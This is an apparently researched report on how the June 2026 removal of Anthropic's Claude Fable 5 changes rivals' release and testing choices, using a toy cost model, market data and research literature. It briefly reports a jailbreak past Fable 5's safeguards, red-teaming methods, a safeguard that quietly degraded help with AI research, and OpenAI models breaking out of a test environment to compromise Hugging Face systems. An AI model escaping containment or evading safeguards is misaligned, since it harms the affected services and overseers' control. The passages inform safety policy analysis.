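# How a leading AI model's sudden removal changes rivals' release and testing decisions

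## What it means for a leading AI model to be removed, and what rivals then decide

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the law firm Steptoe described as "the most capable AI model on the market". Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for every customer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. During the 19 days it was unavailable, any competitor with a model nearly ready had to decide whether to take advantage of Fable 5's absence by releasing sooner or to continue testing.

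The AI models in this report are large neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of text and other data, then sell as chatbots, coding tools or a service for other programmers to build on. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models, and only a few companies make them. The gaps between those companies are small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". So the leader, the company with the strongest product, usually has rivals that are selling something nearly as good or are close to doing so. A removal is any sudden loss of access to a product people already use, and it leaves unmet demand that those rivals can try to serve.

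A leader's removal gives rivals a reason to release quickly, because the opening may close within weeks. But whatever caused the removal may also affect the rival. The June order followed a report that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A rival that believed this had a good reason to slow down. The strength of each incentive depends a good deal on how long the leader will be away, which varies with the cause.

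### Orders, outages and recalls

Outsiders can rarely tell when officials will lift a government order. The June directive reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon without details of the security concern behind it. It barred only foreign nationals from access, but Steptoe explained that under US export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

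The government also made Fable 5's return conditional on Anthropic fixing the "jailbreak", the trick for getting past the safeguards. On the seventh day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173* (June 2026), called that impossible and put the chance of the controls ending by 1 July at slightly under 50%. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government then lifted the controls on 30 June. Some US organisations had approval to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. A rival making plans in mid-June could not tell whether Fable 5 would return in two weeks or six months.

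An outage is a technical failure, and the company that suffers it decides when to restore the model and wants to do so immediately. Most outages end within hours, which is too little time for anyone to finish testing a frontier model. A single outage may therefore send customers to products already on sale, but it gives rivals little reason to move a release date. Repeated outages change what customers expect, so they may give rivals more reason to do so.

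A recall is a maker's decision to withdraw a product after finding a fault. The maker also decides when to bring it back, unless a regulator has a say, and must weigh lost sales against the chance of a second failure. A recall of an AI model should worry rivals more than an outage, because the leader has given up revenue over something it found in its own product. Recalls should also be uncommon, because a developer can often fix a model while people keep using it. Fable 5, for example, stayed on sale while Anthropic replaced a safeguard, present at launch, that quietly degraded the model's help with building advanced AI. Researchers were furious, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and within two days Anthropic had switched to a safeguard that passes such requests to a weaker model and tells the user.

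The categories overlap a little. Anthropic described the June order as "recalling a commercial model", although cutting off American users was strictly the company's own decision. But Anthropic could not restore the models whenever it liked, which is what matters to a rival guessing how long they will be unavailable.

### From a trained model to a public release

The fullest account of what happens between finishing a model and putting it on sale is usually the system card, the report a developer publishes on the model's abilities, dangers and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long.

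Testing begins with capabilities, before training has ended. Anthropic's staff test several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training, against danger thresholds the company wrote beforehand. One threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known chemical or biological weapons; a higher one concerns new weapons and scarce expert skill. Some tests are automated, and others, known as uplift trials, are experiments with people. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help, three worked with only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. In a related exercise, three generalist biologists and three plant-disease specialists were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease.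 Two of the generalists' teams beat all three plant-disease specialists' teams, which Anthropic took as its strongest single sign that the model might stand in for rare expertise. It concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models had.

OpenAI also uses thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for its upcoming model, Astra. Such a result can delay a release regardless of what rivals do.

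Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. For part of this work, Anthropic used a version of the model without its trained refusals to learn what it could do if misused. The next step is to put safeguards in place and try to break them. Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and redirect them to Opus 4.8. Attackers most want to find a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

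Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, but the outside testers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included the research group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer largely chooses which outsiders can test its models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what the results mean for the company's overall risk assessment. Readers of the system card have to take much of this on trust, so a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula examined the card for openness and verifiability. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

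A developer can release a model in stages, first to a small group and later to everyone. Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, two months before it offered comparable abilities to the public in Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). During the June removal, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). So when a leading model is removed, a rival can serve some of the stranded customers right away and the rest after further tests.

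### What "more testing" can mean

Testing time, the weeks between a model being ready to use and its release, is the easiest thing to count but a poor measure of how well a company has tested.

The length of a testing period is an imperfect measure of how much testing was done. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards, so they did much more work than in an ordinary month. A company with spare chips can also run many automated tests at once. (After the removal, Anthropic promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.) The starting point is also unclear. Much of the biological red-teaming used an earlier snapshot, and a count that starts with the finished model leaves out that work.

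Who does the testing may matter more than how long they take. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for flaws in Fable 5's classifiers, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak. The UK institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". In the report that set off the June order, researchers at Amazon described a way past safeguards that various teams had already attacked for thousands of hours. Anthropic maintains that the finding was minor and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. That may well be right, but a new group of people still found a gap.

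Developers can also test for more kinds of risk without testing for longer. The Fable 5 card covers weapons and hacking, as well as child safety, elections, hidden instructions in web pages and the model's tendency to take reckless shortcuts. Another two weeks of hacking tests would not improve testing in the other areas. Tests also help only if someone acts on the results. Anthropic found that the new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of this by changing the standing instructions on its own website, and left the retraining for later models.

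A company can also release a model sooner by using less precise safeguards. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers broadly enough to catch many harmless requests, and acknowledged that it put coverage ahead of precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". A rival could do the same to release weeks earlier, but it would refuse more of its customers' harmless requests. An early release after a removal is therefore weak evidence of careless testing, and a release on the planned date does not show that the testing went ahead as planned.

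### Release, testing and the next model

Rivals decide when to release a model, how much to test it, and how fast to develop the next one. People often confuse these three decisions.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had temporarily limited its own employees' use of one model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the passage on releases but wrongly applied the six weeks to it, reporting a training delay as a release delay. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) made the same mistake.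 *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) correctly reported that the delay was to training, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) added that models already on sale were unaffected.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Freezing releases but not training might delay them even less, since the company's best unreleased model would keep improving while customers saw nothing new for months.

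The decisions affect each other. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back certain larger runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that a pause in development could also delay the release. Staffing links the decisions too, because employees moved to one job are unavailable for another. Anthropic, for example, moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended.

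The June order took two products away from customers and from Anthropic's own foreign employees. This may have slowed some work inside the company, but the order did not forbid anyone to train a successor. A rival with enough staff and chips could bring a release forward, test it for longer than planned and leave its research schedule unchanged, all in the same month. By contrast, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme that would slow research across companies. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain research, and other developers, once informed, stop related research until the model meets set safety thresholds.

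### Drugs, devices and aircraft

Leading AI models have been suddenly removed too few times to draw many conclusions from those cases alone. Drugs, medical devices and aircraft have a longer record of withdrawals, and sellers of competing products faced a similar problem. Customers needed a substitute, but the competing products might have the same fault.

The comparison with drugs and airliners is limited because a new drug or airliner needs official approval before anyone can sell it, so a rival without approval cannot rush to fill the gap. In June 2026, an American AI company could release a finished model whenever it chose. The government review that President Trump had ordered ten days before the shutdown was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Drug and aircraft makers also need time to expand their factories, and fixing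 a fault may mean recalling stock or repairing a fleet one aircraft at a time. Anthropic cut off its customers in an evening and could change a safeguard for all of them at once.

Software companies can also run short of capacity, though, because each user takes up computing power. Even before the order, Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to remove the model from its ordinary subscription plans on 23 June and restore it when it had the capacity.

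## How a rival decides when to stop testing

Suppose a rival has a finished model on the day the leader's goes offline. Each extra week of testing lowers the chance that the model will cause a serious failure, but the rival loses a week of sales. A calculation for a single company shows when the lost sales outweigh the reduction in risk, and how the leader's removal changes the answer. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and money is in millions of dollars.

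### The value and the cost of another week

Let t be the number of weeks of testing and p₀ the chance of a serious failure if the company did none. If testing removes a steady share of the remaining danger, at a rate k, the chance of failure after t weeks is

p₀·e^(−kt)

With k = 0.25, each week removes about 22% of whatever risk is left. If a failure would cost the company L, in lawsuits, lost customers and time off the market, then one more week of testing is worth

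k·p₀·L·e^(−kt)

With p₀ = 0.2 and L = 2,000, testing is worth 100 a week at the start and about 37 a week after four weeks, because there is less risk left to remove. Against this the company has to set the cost of waiting, which is what it expects to lose by releasing a week later:

m + a(t)·g + (1 − a(t))·h·v

Here m is ordinary weekly revenue and a(t) is the chance that the leader is still absent after t weeks. While the leader is absent, the rival also forgoes g, the extra weekly revenue it could earn from that absence. If the leader is present, it has a weekly chance h of launching its next model first, in which case the rival would lose v. That threat is the usual motive for preemption, which means releasing early to take a reward that goes mainly to whoever is first.

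The best time to stop testing, t, is when another week of testing is worth as much as it costs. If each week costs a constant C, then t = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·L/C).

Software engineers have used this reasoning for decades. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes an earlier version by Goel and Okumoto, in which faults cost more to fix after release, but testing costs money and delays the product. If delay is expensive enough, the best policy is not to test at all. Here, too, skipping testing is best once a week's delay costs 100 or more.

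The calculation treats m as lost for good, which is mostly right for frontier models, because a company that releases a week late is unlikely to earn the same money a week later. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can change models very easily. After its launch period, the median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year, and newer versions from other companies took roughly four fifths of what it lost. A model also falls behind its competitors while it is still in testing, so if its release is delayed by a week, it misses the week in which it would have compared best with them.

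How much a rival loses by waiting depends on its customers. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. OpenRouter's buyers can also switch unusually easily. A rival that sells mainly to large companies, which take longer to switch, probably loses less by waiting.

### How a removal moves the release date

Let m = 15, g = 20 and h·v = 5. If the leader is present throughout, a week's delay costs 20 and the rival should test for 6.4 weeks. If the leader is gone indefinitely, the cost rises to 35 and the best testing time falls to 4.2 weeks. For a short absence, let a(t) = e^(−0.35t), so the leader could return at any moment and stays away for about three weeks on average. The best testing time is then 6.1 weeks, close to the 6.4 weeks without a removal, because the leader has only a 12% chance of still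 being away by then.

| Situation | Best testing time | Chance of serious failure at release |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6.4 weeks | 4.0% |
| Indefinite removal | 4.2 weeks | 7.0% |
| Absence averaging about three weeks | 6.1 weeks | 4.4% |
| Indefinite removal, with p₀ = 0.3 and L = 3,000 | 7.4 weeks | 4.7% |
| Absence averaging about three weeks, with p₀ = 0.3 and L = 3,000 | 9.6 weeks | 2.7% |

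A removal adds a reward for speed, g, but it also lifts a threat, h·v. If the rival's beliefs about failure stay the same, it will therefore test for less time only if g is greater than h·v. Suppose the opening were worth only 3 a week, perhaps because the rival had too few chips to serve many new customers. An indefinite removal would then lengthen testing to 6.9 weeks, since the rival would no longer have to worry about the leader launching first. (The threat lifts only partly if the leader can still launch a different model.)

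The short absence has so little effect partly because this rival begins testing on the day of the removal. If it had already tested for four weeks when the leader was removed, the leader would very likely still be away for the next few days. The best testing time would then be about 4.5 weeks instead of 6.4, so the rival should release three or four days after the removal. A removal of a few weeks therefore gives a company a real incentive to stop testing early if its model is almost ready, but little incentive if it has just started testing.

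The last two rows of the table show what happens if the removal also makes the rival more afraid of failure, as it may if the rival's model could have the same fault. In both cases, the rival tests for longer than it would have with no removal. It tests longest after the short absence, because it is still afraid once the chance to release without competition from the leading model has passed.

Less fear is sometimes enough to reverse the result. For an indefinite removal, the expected loss from failure, p₀ times L, has to rise by 75% before the rival tests for as long as it would have with the leader present. For the short absence, about 8% is enough.

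### How quickly testing reduces risk

Assuming a constant k is probably too optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test records from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total time on test grew 11.7-fold, but the average time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold. Testers tend to find and remove the faults that cause the most failures first, then spend longer and longer finding faults that matter less.

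Language models may be similar. In *ARES* (2026), one round of automated repair cut the rate at which red-teaming found failures from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, and trying to eliminate those failures would typically make a model refuse too many harmless requests.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a curve that flattens out sooner, in which the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data. The paper covers lesser harms such as bad advice and toxic language, and excludes catastrophes. Replacing e^(−kt) with a simple curve of this type, 1/(1 + kt), reduces the rival's best testing time to 4.9 weeks without a removal and 2.8 weeks with an indefinite one. The removal still brings the release forward by about two weeks, but the chance of failure at release rises from 4% to 9% without a removal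 and from 7% to 12% with one.

The company can also change k by assigning more people and chips to testing. If a rival responds to an indefinite removal by doubling k to 0.5, and we ignore what the extra work costs, it should release after 3.5 weeks on the original curve, with a 3.5% chance of failure. That is earlier and slightly safer than the 6.4-week release it would have made with the leader present.

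Testing can also continue after release. *Patching the Cloud* found that a vendor that hosts its own software does best to release it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers install it themselves, even though the hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) summarises a 2012 analysis in which testing after release justifies an earlier launch and can still reduce the total failures users experience. This is a good argument for launching a model with faults that are annoying but easy to repair, but a poor one for launching a model that might help someone design a weapon, because a later fix can't take back instructions the model has already given.

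### Guessing the chance and cost of failure

A rival doesn't know p₀ or L, and testing gives only limited information about them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use handle billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the tests may still appear after launch.

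Their remedy is to measure how likely each test request is to produce a dangerous answer, even if it usually produces a safe one, and to extrapolate from the riskiest requests. In one set of forecasts about misuse, they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is impressive for such rare events, but a factor of ten is a large error when choosing a release date. If p₀ were 0.02 instead of 0.2, testing would be worth only 10 a week at the start, and the rival in the example should release immediately.

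More testing won't necessarily show that a model is safe enough to release. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows that demonstrating the very low failure rates required of life-critical software would take an impractical amount of testing. A frontier developer worried about a one-in-a-million disaster has much the same problem, and it also has to allow for people who are trying to cause one.

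Estimates of L are no more reliable. Insurance premiums would ordinarily provide a rough outside estimate, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Errors in L do, however, have a fairly small effect on the best testing time. Doubling L adds 2.8 weeks, whatever its starting value, as long as some testing was already worthwhile.

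So a rival could easily make a bigger mistake about its own model than about the value of the opening. A company that wants to release can also settle on a low p₀ without being obviously dishonest, which is one reason to be suspicious of a calculation made after the leading model was removed.

### Giving defenders a head start

In the calculation so far, waiting reduces harm only if the developer finds and fixes problems in its own model. But waiting can also give other people time to protect themselves. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study this for models that can find flaws in software. They use a game between a developer, a defender who repairs software and an adversary who attacks it.

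The developer moves first and commits to a release window. If the window is zero, the defender and the adversary both get the new model at once. If it is W weeks, the defender gets the model immediately and the adversary gets it W weeks later, when it becomes public. The developer can also withhold it from both.

The defender and adversary then compete, week by week, over up to three software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The adversary only has to find the flaw, or work it out from a released patch, and build an attack. The defender loses whatever the adversary gains. Each side can see all of the other's progress, so the researchers can solve the game by working backwards from the last week. The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed amount for each week the developer keeps the model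 from the adversary.

When the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changes. The better model lets the adversary start doing damage earlier, but users install patches no faster than before. Early access gives the defender the new model while the adversary is still using the previous one. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access period is 24 weeks, which brings the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27. When the analysis was repeated for four steps between successive models, with estimates of the models' abilities varied at random, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

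The case for early access is more convincing than the 24-week figure. The estimates of ability behind that figure came from a panel of five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.1. The researchers also had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the developer faces a real trade-off. With one software flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 12 weeks. The window also shrinks as the cost of delay rises, so a model's removal would shorten the defenders' head start if it raised that cost.

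Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. This is a serious omission for a rival thinking about a removal, because in their game the adversary can get the new abilities from only one developer. If a competitor released an equally capable model in week 6 of a 24-week window, the remaining 18 weeks would do little to hold attackers back.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers adversaries who can obtain similar abilities in other ways, including theft and competitors' releases. Early access then gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they have their protection in place before the public release and before the adversary finds a substitute. The leader's removal temporarily takes away one possible substitute, so a rival that releases to defenders first may protect them better than usual, and can charge them in the meantime. If it releases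 to everyone instead, it may give attackers back an ability they had just lost.

### The harm that other people bear

The developer in *The Oracle's Gambit* cares about defenders' losses as much as its own costs, but a company that maximises profit would include other people's losses in L only if they came back to it as lawsuits, fines or lost sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may invest too little in preventing harm to third parties, and that they risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

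Suppose a failure costs the company 2,000 and outsiders another 2,000. Without a removal, the best testing time is 9.2 weeks for society and 6.4 weeks for the company. An indefinite removal shortens both times equally, so the gap stays at 2.8 weeks. But the company now releases with a 7% chance of failure instead of 4%, which raises the expected loss to outsiders from 80 to 140.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare a developer with a planner who counts everyone's losses. Each can release an AI system to everybody at once, or try it on a limited group first and then decide whether to release it more widely. If they are fairly sure the harm to outsiders is small, both release it to everybody at once. When they are less sure, the planner starts with a limited group, while the developer may still go straight to a full release. When both begin with a trial, the planner generally chooses a smaller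 one, because a trial can hurt outsiders too.

The obvious remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. In one analysis, this works if the developer and the planner agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic, because it then expects to pay less than it should. A developer also can't pay more than it has. A company with too few assets to compensate its victims in full is called judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that large firms can be judgment-proof. For example, a developer with assets of 3,000 has no more financial reason to prevent a loss of 30,000 than a loss of 3,000.

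Customers supply only some of the missing pressure. Tsoy finds that a developer selling its model to other businesses may spend too little on safety because those businesses keep part of the benefit. A business that uses AI may also use more of it than is good for society when outsiders bear part of the cost of a security breach, according to *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026).

Not all economists conclude that companies release too early. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) found that a software monopolist able to patch its product after release would release it later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the sales a new AI model takes from competitors are worth about three quarters of the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. On that estimate, society loses more from a week's delay than the developer does, even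 before a removal leaves customers without the product they were using.

These findings can be reconciled with the calculation. If total harm is twice the company's loss, society should want an earlier release than the company does only if society loses more than twice as much as the company from a week's delay. That could well be true for a model whose likely faults are bugs and bad advice, which mostly hurt its users. It is much less plausible for a model that might help someone attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, because outsiders would bear nearly all of the harm.

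## How many customers a removal frees, and whether rivals can serve them

In the single-company calculation, g stood for the extra weekly revenue a rival could earn while the leader was absent. It depends on how many customers leave the removed product, where they go, how hard it is to switch, how long they expect to wait for the product to return, and whether the rival has enough computing power to serve those who come. In June 2026, most of these factors suggested that g was small, at least at first.

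### Where lost customers go

Economists who study mergers use the diversion ratio from one product to another, which is the share of customers leaving the first who move to the second.

Suppose a model that earns $50 million a week goes offline. Customers who account for 80% of that revenue switch to the leader's own older model, 5% stop spending, 12% go to Rival A and 3% go to other companies. The 12% diversion ratio to Rival A is worth $6 million a week, but if A has enough spare chips for only half of the new work, it can earn only $3 million. That is less than the $5 million a week that the threat of the leader launching its next model first was worth in the earlier example, so an indefinite removal would lead A to test for longer.

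The leader's older model has the largest effect on this estimate. Without it, and if customers split among the other options in the same proportions, Rival A's diversion ratio would be 60% and the opening would be worth $30 million a week. Rival A would win some of these customers with its current model, so only the extra customers a new model would attract are a reason to release it early.

A customer deciding whether to switch compares the rival's model with the one it would otherwise fall back on. If a company would gain $1,000 a week by using the rival's model instead of the leader's older one, but would first have to spend $5,000 adapting and retesting its software, switching pays only if it expects the leader's best model to be unavailable for more than five weeks. Moving back would also cost money, so customers who leave during a long removal may not return when it ends.

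### Three days of Fable 5

*Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by double-digit margins on coding tests. But Fable users could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 during the shutdown, according to *AI #173*. Those who fell back on Opus 4.8 lost a lot of performance and would have recovered little of it by moving to GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 was considerably cheaper and faster. A rival with a new model clearly better than Opus 4.8 had more to gain from the removal.

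The research firm Forrester expected the direct loss from Fable 5's removal to be limited because the model had lasted only 72 hours and companies had not built it deeply into their systems, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog study of the shutdown.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5 made up 11.4% of what American businesses using Ramp's payment services spent on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, according to Fortune (2026), and $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, removing Fable 5 would have put roughly $100 million to $140 million a week at stake.

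If a fifth of that had gone to rivals, as in the example, they would have shared between $20 million and $30 million a week. OpenAI was earning nearly $600 million a week at the end of June, judging by *Financial Times* figures that the programmer Willison cites in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Even if OpenAI had won every customer who left, its revenue would have risen by only about 4% or 5%. The fifth is a guess, and demand may have been stronger in June than after Fable 5 came back, because the model returned with usage limits and a filter that blocked more harmless coding requests, and it faced a new OpenAI model. Even a tenth of this money could still be worth a great deal to a small company.

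### Measured switching

The OpenRouter marketplace has the most detailed usage figures. *Quantitative Analysis* counted the tokens, or fragments of text, that users sent to each company's models.

| Week in June | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic | Zhipu | OpenAI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 15.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
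| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 11.3% |

Zhipu is a Beijing company that launched a model called GLM-5.2 just after Fable 5 went offline. The study concluded that Zhipu took most of the share Anthropic lost. That is possible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. MiniMax, another Chinese company, lost 4.3 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, more than Anthropic's 3.1, and nobody had removed any of its models. Zhipu also gained more than twice as much share as Anthropic lost, so much of its growth must have come from elsewhere. (Its starting share wasn't really zero, either. The study's daily figures for an older Zhipu model imply between 1% and 2%.)

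The timing also suggests that GLM-5.2's release mattered more to Zhipu's traffic than Fable 5's removal. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, Zhipu's traffic was slightly below its average for early June. It rose fivefold the next day, when GLM-5.2 became available on OpenRouter. Fable 5's absence may have made programmers more willing to try GLM-5.2, but the absence alone hadn't sent them to Zhipu. OpenAI's gain looks more like customers switching because of the removal, since OpenAI had no new model on general sale that month.

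Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable 5 launched to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. That was still about a fifth more than in the week before the launch.

Business spending changed even less. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell 0.1 points, to 39.5%. These figures would not show the change if a company moved half its work to OpenAI but kept paying both.

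Card payments are weak evidence of such a shift. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that OpenAI received 49.9% of spending on AI platforms in June and Anthropic received 47.6%. In July, Anthropic received 67.9% and OpenAI 30.0%. Some customers may have moved to OpenAI during the removal and then gone back. But total AI spending in Slash's sample fell by about 40% from May to June before doubling in July, so a few large bills could explain the whole change in shares.

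Anthropic's revenue shows no lasting damage from the removal. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, which included most of the removal, and $16.8 billion in the third. Growth this fast could easily hide the loss of a few per cent in June, but not a mass departure of customers.

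Social media gave a more dramatic impression. Some programmers wrote that they had finished projects with GLM-5.2 over a weekend and noticed nothing wrong, while others complained that it went round in circles and doubted itself. These posts give some idea of what the model was like to use, but they don't show how many people changed supplier or whether anyone who tried GLM-5.2 stopped paying Anthropic.

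### Zhipu's share price

Investors reacted much more strongly than customers. Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% on 15 June before losing some of that gain (Quartz, 2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the market had "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created" (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*).

The removal was only one possible reason for the rise. Zhipu had just launched GLM-5.2, and Wall Street banks were raising their bets on Chinese AI developers. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) attributed the wider rally in Chinese AI shares to Beijing's measures to expand the use of AI and its plans to make listing easier for AI companies.

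A share price also reflects what investors expect over many years, so it is weak evidence of customers won in June. The investment bank Jefferies doubted that the ban would bring Chinese developers meaningful revenue, because most companies buy AI through a developer's own service instead of running open models themselves, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. The rally may still have affected Zhipu's decisions. By late June, Zhipu was considering a share sale worth several billion dollars, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to release impressive models quickly even if few customers are switching.

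### Who had the chips

Companies rarely publish how much spare computing capacity they have, but chips were scarce in June 2026. *AI #173* noted that rental prices were rising because demand exceeded supply. Anthropic was short of capacity before the removal, and *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that Ramp's lead economist had listed the resulting decline in service as one of the threats to Anthropic's position.

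A rival that runs short of computing capacity can limit each customer's use, accept slower service or take chips away from research. It can't fix the shortage within a few weeks by buying more. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, but only about half of that was due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Similarly, Airbus had a full order book when regulators grounded its competitor's best-selling jet.

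Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable chips can run the model. Other companies could therefore serve customers when Zhipu had no spare capacity. But Zhipu's licence lets them do so without paying Zhipu, so an open-weight model can take on many of the leader's customers and still earn its developer little.

A removal also frees some of the leader's own chips. Anthropic could move the chips that had been running Fable 5 to research or to training its next model. When Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions in July, Willison (2026) wondered in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* whether the company would have to cut back on training to serve the extra users.

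The removal probably freed only a modest number of chips for research in June, because most customers fell back on Opus 4.8, which also needs chips. Anthropic also had to build a new filter, and its foreign employees had lost access to its best models. Still, a rival would have been unwise to assume that Anthropic's research had paused for the 19 days. When the leader returns, the risk that it will launch a better model first may be as high as before the removal, or slightly higher.

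### Several suppliers, and models nobody can switch off

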